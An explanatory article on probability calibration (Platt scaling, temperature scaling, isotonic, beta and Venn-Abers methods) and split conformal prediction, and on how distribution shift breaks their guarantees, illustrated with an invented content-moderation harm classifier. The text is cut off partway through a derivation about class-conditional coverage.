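# Platt scaling and split conformal prediction under distribution shift: when calibrated probabilities and coverage guarantees fail

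## What do a calibrated score and a coverage guarantee promise?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or regular, or scans into healthy or ill. Most classifiers compute a number, or score, for each case before choosing a class, and anyone who acts on the output will want to know how far to trust that score. Probability calibration turns the score into a probability that matches how often the predicted event happens. Conformal prediction turns it into a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate chosen beforehand. Both methods leave the trained classifier unchanged and fit a small correction on labelled examples that were not used in training, called the calibration data. The deployment data are the cases the classifier later processes in use.

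Platt scaling is the best-known calibration method. John Platt used it around 2000 to get probabilities from a type of classifier that does not produce them. Split conformal prediction is the simplest widely used form of conformal prediction. Both methods support statements about reliability, but these assume that deployment cases resemble the calibration cases, which is often untrue. For example, a hospital may open a clinic in a healthier district, a camera may get dirty, or a moderation filter fitted on a test set in which half the examples are harmful may be used on traffic that is almost entirely harmless.

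### Scores, logits and thresholds

Content moderation shows where the number comes from. In Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, the moderators under test are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before answering, such a model computes a raw number for each of the two words, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the pair into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

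The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. That difference is also a logit in the older, statistical sense, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A difference of 0 means a probability of 0.5, 2 means 0.88, and −2 means 0.12. The moderator flags the item if the probability reaches a chosen threshold. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reads a "flag logit" of this kind from six general-purpose language models.

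As an example, an invented harm classifier gives each item one raw score z. Scores for benign items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores for harmful items follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The calibration data contain equal numbers of benign and harmful items. A threshold at z = 1 catches 84% of harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of benign ones. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces the share of benign items flagged to about 2%, but misses half the harmful ones.

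If we pick a harmful item and a benign item at random, the harmful one has the higher score z about 92% of the time. This figure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of how well a classifier ranks. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every z leaves it at 92%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that any strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged.

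A good ranking is not evidence that the probabilities are right. If someone reads z directly as a logit, an item with z = 1 gets a probability of 0.73. But the two bell curves are equally high at z = 1, so half of the calibration items with that score are harmful. At z = 0, the same reading gives 0.5, but the true share of harmful items is about 0.12. Anyone who trusted the 0.73 would send too many harmless messages to review. Platt scaling is meant to correct this kind of error by fitting a two-parameter curve from z to a probability.

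### When is a probability calibrated?

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. For example, 80% of the items given a 0.8 probability of being harmful should turn out to be harmful. If Y = 1 for a harmful item and f(X) is the stated probability, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s.

The idea of calibration came from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and gives the share of times it rained for each group. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie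 on the diagonal.

Calibration can't be checked on a single forecast. If a classifier gives an item a 0.7 probability of being harmful, the error is 0.3 if the item is harmful and 0.7 if it isn't. But if seven out of ten items scored 0.7 are harmful, the scores are perfectly calibrated, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Calibration is defined by averaging over a population, so a classifier calibrated on one population will generally be miscalibrated on another. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) makes this point about calibration maps fitted on held-out data. Afrin and Shihab make it about language models that grade other models' answers, noting that calibration holds for one distribution and is not an intrinsic property of the grader.

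### Putting a number on the error

Lane counts 82 major metrics of miscalibration. The most common is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|$$

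Here M is the number of bins, N the number of cases, n_m the number in bin m, p̄_m their average stated probability and ȳ_m the share that turned out positive. Suppose a moderator has scored 100 items, and three bins of equal width look like this:

| Stated probability | Items | Average stated | Harmful items | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
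| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11. The moderator is overconfident because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high.

If all 100 items go into one bin, the average stated probability is 0.42 and the share of harmful items is 0.41, so the ECE drops to 0.01 even though the moderator has not changed. The errors at the two ends have opposite signs, so they cancel when the bin is wide enough to include both.

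Narrow bins have the opposite problem and tend to inflate ECE. A bin with four items will rarely show exactly the right frequency even if every probability is correct, and ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the size of this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected estimate is about K/(6n), with K equal bins and n cases. Ten bins and 100 cases give 0.017, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.13 where the real gap is zero. With 10,000 cases, the typical gap falls to about 0.013.

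No choice of bins avoids this problem. Chatterjee and Barber also prove that no estimator can be accurate for every distribution, however large the sample, so an estimator must rely on some assumption about how smoothly the true frequency varies with the stated probability. Their estimator does not use fixed bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. In their simulations and on sentiment classifiers, this tracked the true squared error more closely than binned estimates did. It can still miss miscalibration that switches sign over ranges of probability too narrow for the data to resolve.

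The choice of bins can change the reported ECE. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice knowledge test differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20, because the model's stated confidences clustered at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Hu guards against this by pooling seven benchmarks of about 200 items each before computing the main figure, and by repeating the calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of items instead of bins of equal width. The ranking of the models did not change.

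Two versions of ECE are easily confused because they bin different probabilities. Binary ECE uses the probability of the positive class, here "harmful". Confidence ECE uses the probability of whichever label the model chose and compares it with how often that label was right. Silva Filho and colleagues compute both on the same 30 toy predictions and get 0.187 for binary ECE, with one class taken as positive, and 0.212 for confidence ECE. Hu's figures are confidence ECE.

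Two other measures avoid bins by scoring each case separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − y)², averaged over cases. Log loss is the average of −ln(p) for harmful items and −ln(1 − p) for benign ones. If the classifier gives an item a 0.9 probability of being harmful and it is harmful, the Brier score is 0.01 and the log loss 0.11; if it is benign, they are 0.81 and 2.30. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probability of exactly 0 for something that happens makes the loss infinite, so a single wrong label in the test data can swamp the average. Afrin and Shihab clip their probabilities at one in a million for this reason. Both measures are proper, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

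Proper scores also penalise a classifier for failing to separate the classes, which ECE does not. A classifier that answers 0.5 for every item in balanced data has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.25, whereas the best possible conversion of the invented harm classifier's z into probabilities would score about 0.11. Silva Filho and colleagues show how a proper score splits into a calibration part, which a better map could remove, and a refinement part, which comes from giving the same probability to cases of different classes and which no relabelling of the scale can remove. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models ranked in Hu's tests, at 0.127, but it also missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others.

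### Prediction sets and coverage

For each case, conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a prediction set, a list of the labels that remain plausible. If the two possible labels are harmful and benign, the set can be {harmful}, {benign}, both, or sometimes neither.

Split conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an item. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives that label. An item with probability 0.8 of being harmful then has a nonconformity score of 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.8 for "benign". The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold computed from the calibration data. With a threshold of 0.5, this item gets {harmful}; with 0.9 it gets both labels, and with 0.1 it gets none.

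Coverage is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the true label. A user who asks for 90% coverage gets at least 90%, on average, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the usual definition of exchangeability, which is that the joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Loosely, if somebody shuffled the new case in among the calibration cases, there would be no statistical way to pick it out. The guarantee holds even if the model behind the scores is bad, but a bad model produces larger sets.

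The 90% is called marginal coverage because it refers to all cases together. Class-conditional coverage is the same share computed within one true class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that marginal coverage is the average of the class-conditional figures, weighted by how common each class is. If half the items are harmful, 98% coverage for benign items and 82% for harmful ones average out to 90%. The guarantee then holds even though the sets for 18% of harmful items leave out the right answer. Coverage figures also mean little without the size of the sets. The same paper points out that an infinite threshold always satisfies any coverage requirement, since every set then contains every label.

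### How deployment data can differ

Let X be the input, such as the text of a message, and Y its true label. Their joint distribution can be factored in two ways. The first combines the class proportions, P(Y), with what the cases in each class look like, P(X given Y). The second combines the mix of inputs, P(X), with the chance of each label for a given input, P(Y given X). Researchers name the kinds of shift by which of these four parts changes. For label shift and covariate shift, the table follows *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), and it adds two rows.

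| Kind of shift | P(Y) | P(X) | P(X given Y) | P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | moves | moves | fixed | moves |
| Covariate shift | can move | moves | usually moves | fixed |
| Severity shift | can stay fixed | moves | moves | usually moves |
| New labelling rule | usually moves | fixed | moves | moves |

In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. For example, harmful messages might become rarer while the ones that do arrive are of the same sort as before. González and colleagues argue that P(Y given X) can change even though what counts as harmful has not. An ambiguous message is more likely to be innocent in a place where nearly all messages are innocent. They conclude that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples whose class proportions differ.

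Covariate shift changes which inputs turn up but not the probability of each label given the full input. A calibrated probability that used everything in the input would stay calibrated, but one based on a score may not, because inputs with different label probabilities can get the same score. Suppose that forum posts and private messages can both score z = 1, and that at this score 30% of the posts and 70% of the messages are harmful. With equal numbers of each at z = 1, half the items there are harmful. If private messages grow to three quarters of those items, the harmful share rises to 60%, although no individual item's probability of being harmful has changed.

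Label shift and covariate shift can coincide. When the input fully determines the class, a change in class proportions fits both definitions. To distinguish them, González and colleagues add the condition that P(X given Y) changes under covariate shift.

In severity shift, the cases within a class become milder, more severe or more degraded, so their scores change. González and colleagues classify one example, a damaged sensor, as covariate shift, which assumes that the damage leaves P(Y given X) unchanged. That is a strong assumption, because a washed-out picture probably shows fog if the camera works properly but could show anything if the camera is failing.

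A new labelling rule changes the labels but not the texts. To study this, Ding and colleagues built a test set in which human annotators assigned each text to one of five tiers, from benign to extreme. Half the texts are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. Under a strict policy only benign texts are safe, so 50% of the set is unsafe. A moderate policy also accepts the low tier, which reduces the unsafe share to 37.5%, and a loose policy reduces it to 25%. Because P(X) stays fixed, no test on unlabelled inputs could detect the change of policy.

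*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that any type of distribution shift affects the coverage of conformal prediction through the distribution of the nonconformity scores.

### Two meanings of severity

Researchers use "severity" in two senses. In computer vision it usually means how corrupted the input is. Test sets of corrupted images are graded by severity, with 5 the worst, and the subject of the picture stays the same at every grade. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with the conformal threshold fitted on clean images. Under reduced contrast, coverage was 0.600 at severity 3 and 0.053 at severity 5, where about three quarters of the images received an empty prediction set.

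In medicine and content moderation, severity means how grave the condition or harm is. Doctors have long known that a test's accuracy depends on it. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (2017) lists severity among the reasons a diseased person's chance of testing positive differs between populations. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where disease is common typically catches a smaller share of the ill, and wrongly flags fewer of the healthy, when used where disease is rarer. According to *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* (2024), data sets heavy with mild diabetic retinopathy can yield eye-scan algorithms that are better at finding mild disease but miss severe cases, and the reverse also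 happens.

Ding and colleagues compared a language model's risk scores, assigned from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, with the five harm tiers human annotators chose from for 1,000 items. The rank correlation was 0.83 for user prompts and 0.81 for model responses, so items that annotators judged more harmful tended to score higher.

In the invented harm classifier, both kinds of severity move or reshape a bell curve. Milder harm moves the mean of the harmful curve from 2 towards the benign mean of 0. Degraded input, such as a garbled transcript, can change both curves, because the garbling does not depend on what the speaker meant.

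## How does Platt scaling turn scores into probabilities?

Platt scaling assumes that the log odds of the positive class follow a straight line in the score. With slope a and intercept b, the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = az + b$$

The probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as z increases. Changing the intercept moves the curve left or right, and changing the slope makes it steeper or flatter. For the invented harm classifier, the right values are a = 2 and b = −2. An item with z = 1 then gets log odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Reading z itself as a logit would give 0.73.

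Platt (1999) introduced the method in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between two classes and gives each case a score that is positive on one side and negative on the other, but isn't a probability. Researchers could already train a similar classifier to produce probabilities directly, but it needed many more of the training examples to score a new case. Platt trained the SVM as usual, then fitted a sigmoid curve to convert its scores into probabilities. Across three data sets, these probabilities were about as good as those from the direct approach.

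### Fitting the slope and intercept

Fitting the curve to the SVM's training examples would match it to the wrong distribution, because training tends to put some of them at a score of exactly 1 or −1, which rarely happens with new cases. Platt suggested keeping 30% of the data out of training and fitting the curve on that. When data are scarce, one can instead split them into three parts, train on two, score the third, and rotate until every example has a score from a model that was not trained on it.

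The next step is to choose the a and b that minimize the log loss on these scores:

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_{i}\Bigl[t_i \ln p_i + (1-t_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Bigr]$$

Normally the target t would be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Platt used slightly softer targets, which depend on the numbers of positive and negative calibration cases, N₊ and N₋:

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

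With 10 harmful items and 90 benign ones, the targets are 0.917 and 0.011. With 1,000 of each, they are 0.999 and 0.001, so the smoothing fades with more data. The smoothing matters most when the calibration set is small and every harmful item in it scores above every benign one. With targets of 0 and 1, a steeper curve would always fit such data better, so the slope would grow without limit and nearly every later item would get a probability near 0 or 1. The softer targets give the slope a finite best value. They hardly change the overall level of the probabilities, because the sum of the targets differs from the number of positive cases by less than one.

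Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that this loss is convex. Unless all the scores are identical, it has a single minimum, which a simple Newton's method finds. They also found a bug and numerical problems in Platt's published pseudocode. On one data set, the pseudocode produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit, while their version produced none. Their paper and Platt's both write the exponent as Az + B, without the minus sign, so the running example has A = −2 and B = 2 in their notation.

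At the lowest point, two equations hold:

$$\sum_i (t_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i z_i\,(t_i - p_i) = 0$$

The first equation makes the average fitted probability equal the average target, which is essentially the share of positive cases in the calibration data. The second makes the errors, weighted by score, sum to zero. Neither equation guarantees that the probability at a particular score is right, because that depends on whether the true log odds are a linear function of the score.

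### Why the curve is exact for two equal bell curves

Suppose that a share π of the cases are positive, and let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the scores in the positive and negative classes. Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the two densities are normal with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance σ², the first term is

$$\ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \frac{(z-\mu_0)^2 - (z-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

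The z² terms cancel because the variances are equal, and what remains is a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{slope}}\left(z - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the invented harm classifier, the class means are 0 and 2, the variance within each class is 1, and half the items are harmful. The slope is 2, the midpoint is 1 and the last term is 0, so the log odds are 2(z − 1), or 2z − 2.

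The slope is the distance between the two class means divided by the variance, and it doesn't depend on the class proportions. If the means were 1 apart, the slope would be only 1, because a given rise in the score would be weaker evidence of harm.

The class proportions affect only the intercept, which also depends on the midpoint between the classes. If one in ten calibration items were harmful, ln(π/(1 − π)) would be −2.2 and the log odds would be 2z − 4.2. The probability would then be 0.1 instead of 0.5 at z = 1, and 0.45 instead of 0.88 at z = 2.

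Platt scaling estimates the slope and intercept from the calibration data and then keeps them fixed. If the class proportions change later, the intercept will be wrong, and if the classes move closer together or further apart, the slope will be wrong.

The result about the intercept doesn't depend on normally distributed scores. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) studied classifiers trained on data with most of the common, negative class removed to balance the classes. Deleting negative cases at random raises the true log odds of every remaining case by the same amount. If one negative case in ten is kept, that amount is ln 10, or about 2.3.

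The logistic curve is exact whenever the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' score densities is linear in the score, even if the densities aren't normal. Platt saw that the scores of real SVMs were far from normal, and that the two densities looked roughly exponential where they overlapped. The ratio of two exponentials is also an exponential, so the log odds are still linear there.

The result does not hold when the variances are unequal. If the harmful scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the log odds would contain a z² term. They would be lowest at about z = −0.67 and would rise again below that, so a very low score would become evidence of harm. Researchers before Platt had tried fitting two bell curves with separate variances to SVM scores. Platt objected that the bell curves fit poorly and that this method can give a probability that falls as the score rises.

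### Temperature scaling and other calibrators

In *On calibration of modern neural networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that networks had become more accurate but tended to produce poorly calibrated probabilities. Petej (2025), in *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library*, describes the paper as among the first rigorous studies of calibration in deep networks. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number T, fitted on calibration data. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

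With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept, so it can't correct a classifier that systematically favours one class. If we treat the invented harm classifier's z as a logit, an item with z = 0 gets a probability of 0.5 at any temperature, although the true probability is 0.12. The best-fitting T for this classifier is close to 1, so temperature scaling would barely change its probabilities.

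Isotonic regression drops the logistic curve and assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and averages neighbouring outcomes that are out of order. Suppose six cases, in order of score, have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method averages them, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is a step function that can follow any rising pattern, but it often assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends, which is risky under log loss.

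Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a three-parameter curve applied to a probability q that the classifier already produces:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\ln q - b\ln(1-q) + c$$

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the logit of q. When they differ, the curve can bend differently near 0 than near 1.

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case added to the calibration data as a negative and once as a positive. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, which a formula combines into one:

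$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

If a new case scores between the fourth and fifth of the six cases above, it gets 0.33 when added as a negative and 1 when added as a positive, which gives a combined probability of 0.6. The gap is wide because there are only six cases, and it narrows with more data. If the data are exchangeable, the theorem behind the method guarantees that whichever of the two probabilities was fitted with the case's true label is calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, go further than the theorem when they describe the pair as an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability.

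### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose a score takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and 10% of the items are harmful at the two lower scores and 90% at the two upper ones. With unlimited calibration data, Platt scaling fits a slope of about 1.02 and an intercept of 0. It gives items at z = 1 a probability of 0.735 and items at z = 3 a probability of 0.955, when both should get 0.9. The expected calibration error is 0.11. More data would not correct the curve, because the errors at the middle and outer scores balance and the two equations from the fit already hold exactly.

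Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, also show that the Platt curve can be miscalibrated even when fitted to the whole population. In their counterexample, the original forecasts are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They use a lenient measure of miscalibration, the average distance from the Platt-scaled forecasts to the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, and find that it stays above zero. ECE is never smaller than that distance, so it stays above zero too.

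Isotonic regression does have a guarantee, though a loose one. Rossellini and colleagues define a "cutoff" calibration error. For each range of stated probabilities, it sums the outcomes minus the probabilities for the cases in that range, then divides by the total number of cases. The error is the largest such figure over all ranges, ignoring sign. With 95% probability, isotonic regression keeps this error below about 35/√n for n calibration cases, whatever the distribution. The bound is 0.35 for 10,000 cases, and lowering it to 0.05 would take about 500,000. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors may be much smaller.

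They also propose a repair for Platt scaling. If the fitted curve's cutoff error on the calibration data exceeds a tolerance, the repair discards the curve and gives every case the average outcome. This fallback is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases. They suggest a tolerance of about 22/√n for n calibration cases. In the example with four scores, the cutoff error is 0.041, so the repair would not reliably detect the problem with fewer than about 300,000 calibration cases.

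More flexible methods also have a disadvantage, because they have more to estimate from the calibration data. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, and Rossellini and colleagues acknowledge that it has performed well when those data are scarce.

### A benchmark without distribution shift

A study by Manokhin and Grønhaug helps show how often these limits matter in practice. They tested 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tasks from TabArena, a curated collection of real tables from fields such as finance and healthcare. They split each task's data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, which gives 3,150 runs per calibrator. When a run used a calibrator, they held out part of the training data to fit it. They chose data sets without distribution shift, so the test cases resembled the calibration cases.

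| Calibrator | Average change in log loss | Runs in which log loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |

Platt scaling improved the log loss in about half the runs, but its average result was still good, which suggests that large gains on badly calibrated classifiers outweighed the losses elsewhere. Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log loss but cut the Brier score by 3.74%, as we would expect if a few predicted probabilities of 0 or 1 were wrong. A fifth method, a software package called Pearsonify, made the log loss markedly worse.

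Calibration mainly harmed classifiers that were already good. Three of the best, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked ahead of their own calibrated versions on log loss. TabICL is a neural network pretrained for tabular data, while the other two build their predictions step by step from many small models. Manokhin and Grønhaug conclude that the two most common calibrators, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, can consistently worsen the log loss and Brier score of the best recent classifiers for tabular data.

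Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that some of this damage may come from the smaller training set rather than the calibration curve. Their AUROC figures support that. A rising Platt curve can't change the AUROC, so the slight drop in average AUROC with Platt scaling (less than one percent) is most likely due to the loss of training data. The study also has no significance tests, and the classifiers weren't tuned.

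The choice of input could also explain part of the result. Phelps and colleagues prove that Platt scaling distorts the output of a perfect classifier if it takes the classifier's probabilities q as input instead of their logits. The fitted log odds are then a straight line in q, while the correct ones are ln(q/(1 − q)). With logits as input, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave the probabilities unchanged. Manokhin and Grønhaug define a calibrator as a map from probabilities to probabilities, and their formula for Platt scaling has no logit step. If they fed it probabilities, the benchmark understates how well Platt scaling can work for a good classifier.

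Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend both Venn-Abers methods and beta calibration, but they emphasise Venn-Abers. A follow-up paper, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026), prescribes Venn-Abers for five classifiers that rank cases well but are poorly calibrated. In the same paper, however, beta calibration matched Venn-Abers on one of the five and did slightly better on the other four. For XGBoost, a tree-based program, beta calibration cut log loss by 11.2% and Venn-Abers by 10.8%.

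Even Venn-Abers made CatBoost worse, raising its log loss by 2.1% on average and improving it in only 24% of runs. Before calibration, a statistical test found significant miscalibration in 40% of CatBoost's runs and 96.7% of XGBoost's, so there was much less to correct in CatBoost. Manokhin also reports that temperature scaling did the least harm to well-calibrated classifiers, but this is hard to check because the original study lists Pearsonify, not temperature scaling, as its fifth calibrator.

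Petej, who co-wrote a 2015 paper on Venn-Abers prediction, found a similar ordering on artificial data with 2,000 cases for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing. Without shift, the average ECE was 0.057 for uncalibrated classifiers, 0.049 with Platt scaling, 0.038 with isotonic regression and 0.025 with Venn-Abers. Platt scaling again made calibration worse in some cases, raising XGBoost's ECE from 0.030 to 0.085 on the five-class problems. Several of the reported errors are exactly zero, which the ordinary binned formula would almost never give on 1,000 cases, so these figures are probably not comparable with ECEs from other studies.

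## Why do split conformal sets contain the true label, and for which cases?

Platt scaling gives correct probabilities only if the true log odds are a linear function of the score. Split conformal prediction needs no such assumption because it uses only the order of the calibration scores. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, that order is enough to guarantee coverage on average, but coverage can be far lower for some kinds of case.

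### Computing the threshold

In outline, the procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe has four steps:

1. Train the classifier, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take n new labelled examples as calibration data. For each one, compute the nonconformity score of its true label, such as one minus the probability the classifier gives that label.
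3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set contains each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rank k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label. For 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

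The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, the formula selects the 91st smallest score, which covers a new case 90.1% of the time. The proof below shows that the 90th smallest score would cover it only 90/101 of the time, or 89.1%.

As with Platt scaling, the calibration examples can't also be training examples, because their scores would usually be too low, and so would the threshold. A subtler mistake is to compare two models on the calibration data, pick the one with the lower error and then compute its threshold from the same data. The guarantee no longer holds in that case either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), includes this mistake as an exercise. The training data can come from a completely different population. That may make the classifier worse and the sets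 larger, but it doesn't affect coverage.

### The rank argument

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and let s_new be the score of the new case's true label, which is unknown at prediction time. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when s_new is at or below the threshold, so coverage depends only on where s_new falls among the calibration scores.

Suppose that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 of them together. Then s_new is at or below the kth smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among the n + 1 scores is k or lower. If the cases are exchangeable, s_new is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. This is the only step that uses exchangeability. It follows that

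$$P(\text{set contains the true label}) = P(\text{rank of } s_{\text{new}} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can raise coverage above the upper limit but can't lower it below 1 − α.

The rest of the proof is counting, so it can't make up for a failure of the exchangeability step. If deployment cases tend to have higher scores than calibration cases, s_new will tend to rank near the top and coverage will fall. Weighted conformal prediction and adaptive conformal inference are attempts to avoid assuming exchangeability. The first gives some calibration scores more weight than others, and the second adjusts the threshold as new labels arrive.

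The proof also does not require the classifier to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that random-noise scores still give valid coverage, but the sets are then random collections of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

### Coverage from a single calibration set

The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases, but a deployed classifier has only one calibration set. Its long-run coverage could be higher or lower than 90%, depending on which examples that set contains.

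We can work out how much coverage varies if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. If there are no ties, replacing each score with the share of the population whose scores are at or below it turns the n calibration scores into n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

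For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Slightly under half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 examples the standard deviation is about 0.01. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly this many because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

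Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that choosing a higher-ranked score as the threshold makes a particular calibration set more likely to give the desired coverage. With 99 examples, the 94th smallest score gives at least 90% coverage for about 94% of calibration sets, compared with about 54% for the 90th smallest. The higher rank also makes the prediction sets larger.

### Prediction sets for the harm classifier

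When half the items are harmful, the correct Platt curve for the invented harm classifier has log odds of 2z − 2. Suppose there are enough calibration data to ignore sampling error, and the target is 90%. The threshold is then 0.637. The set includes "harmful" when z is at least 0.718 and "benign" when z is at most 1.282, so the two ranges overlap:

| Score z | Prediction set | Share of benign items | Share of harmful items |
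|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.718 | {benign} | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.718 to 1.282 | {benign, harmful} | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Above 1.282 | {harmful} | 10.0% | 76.4% |

The sets cover 90% of each class, and 13.6% of items get both labels. The other 86.4% get a single label, which is right 88.4% of the time. A moderation team might act on the single labels automatically and send items with both labels to a human reviewer.

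With a coverage target of 99%, 62% of items would get both labels. With a target of 80%, no item would get both, and 7.7% would get an empty set. The classifier's best guess is right 84% of the time, so coverage can be as low as 80% only if some sets leave out the best guess.

### How a valid guarantee can miss most of one class

The harm classifier reaches 90% in both classes because the classes are equally common and their score distributions mirror each other. In general, the guarantee fixes only the weighted average. With two classes, if π is the share of cases in a class and c is the coverage in that class,

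$$\text{marginal coverage} = \pi_{\text{common}}\, c_{\text{common}} + \pi_{\text{rare}}\, c_{\text{rare}}$$

If marginal coverage is exactly 1 − α, this rearranges to

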